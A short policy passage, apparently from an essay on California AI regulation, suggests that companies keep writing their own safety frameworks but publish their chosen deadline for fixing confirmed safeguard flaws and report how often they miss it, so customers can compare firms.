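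California could let companies keep writing their own frameworks but make vagueness less rewarding by requiring certain figures. For example, each company could choose its own deadline for dealing with a confirmed flaw in a safeguard, but would have to publish it and report how often it missed the deadline. A company that chose a year could comply easily, but its customers would see that a rival had promised 30 days.
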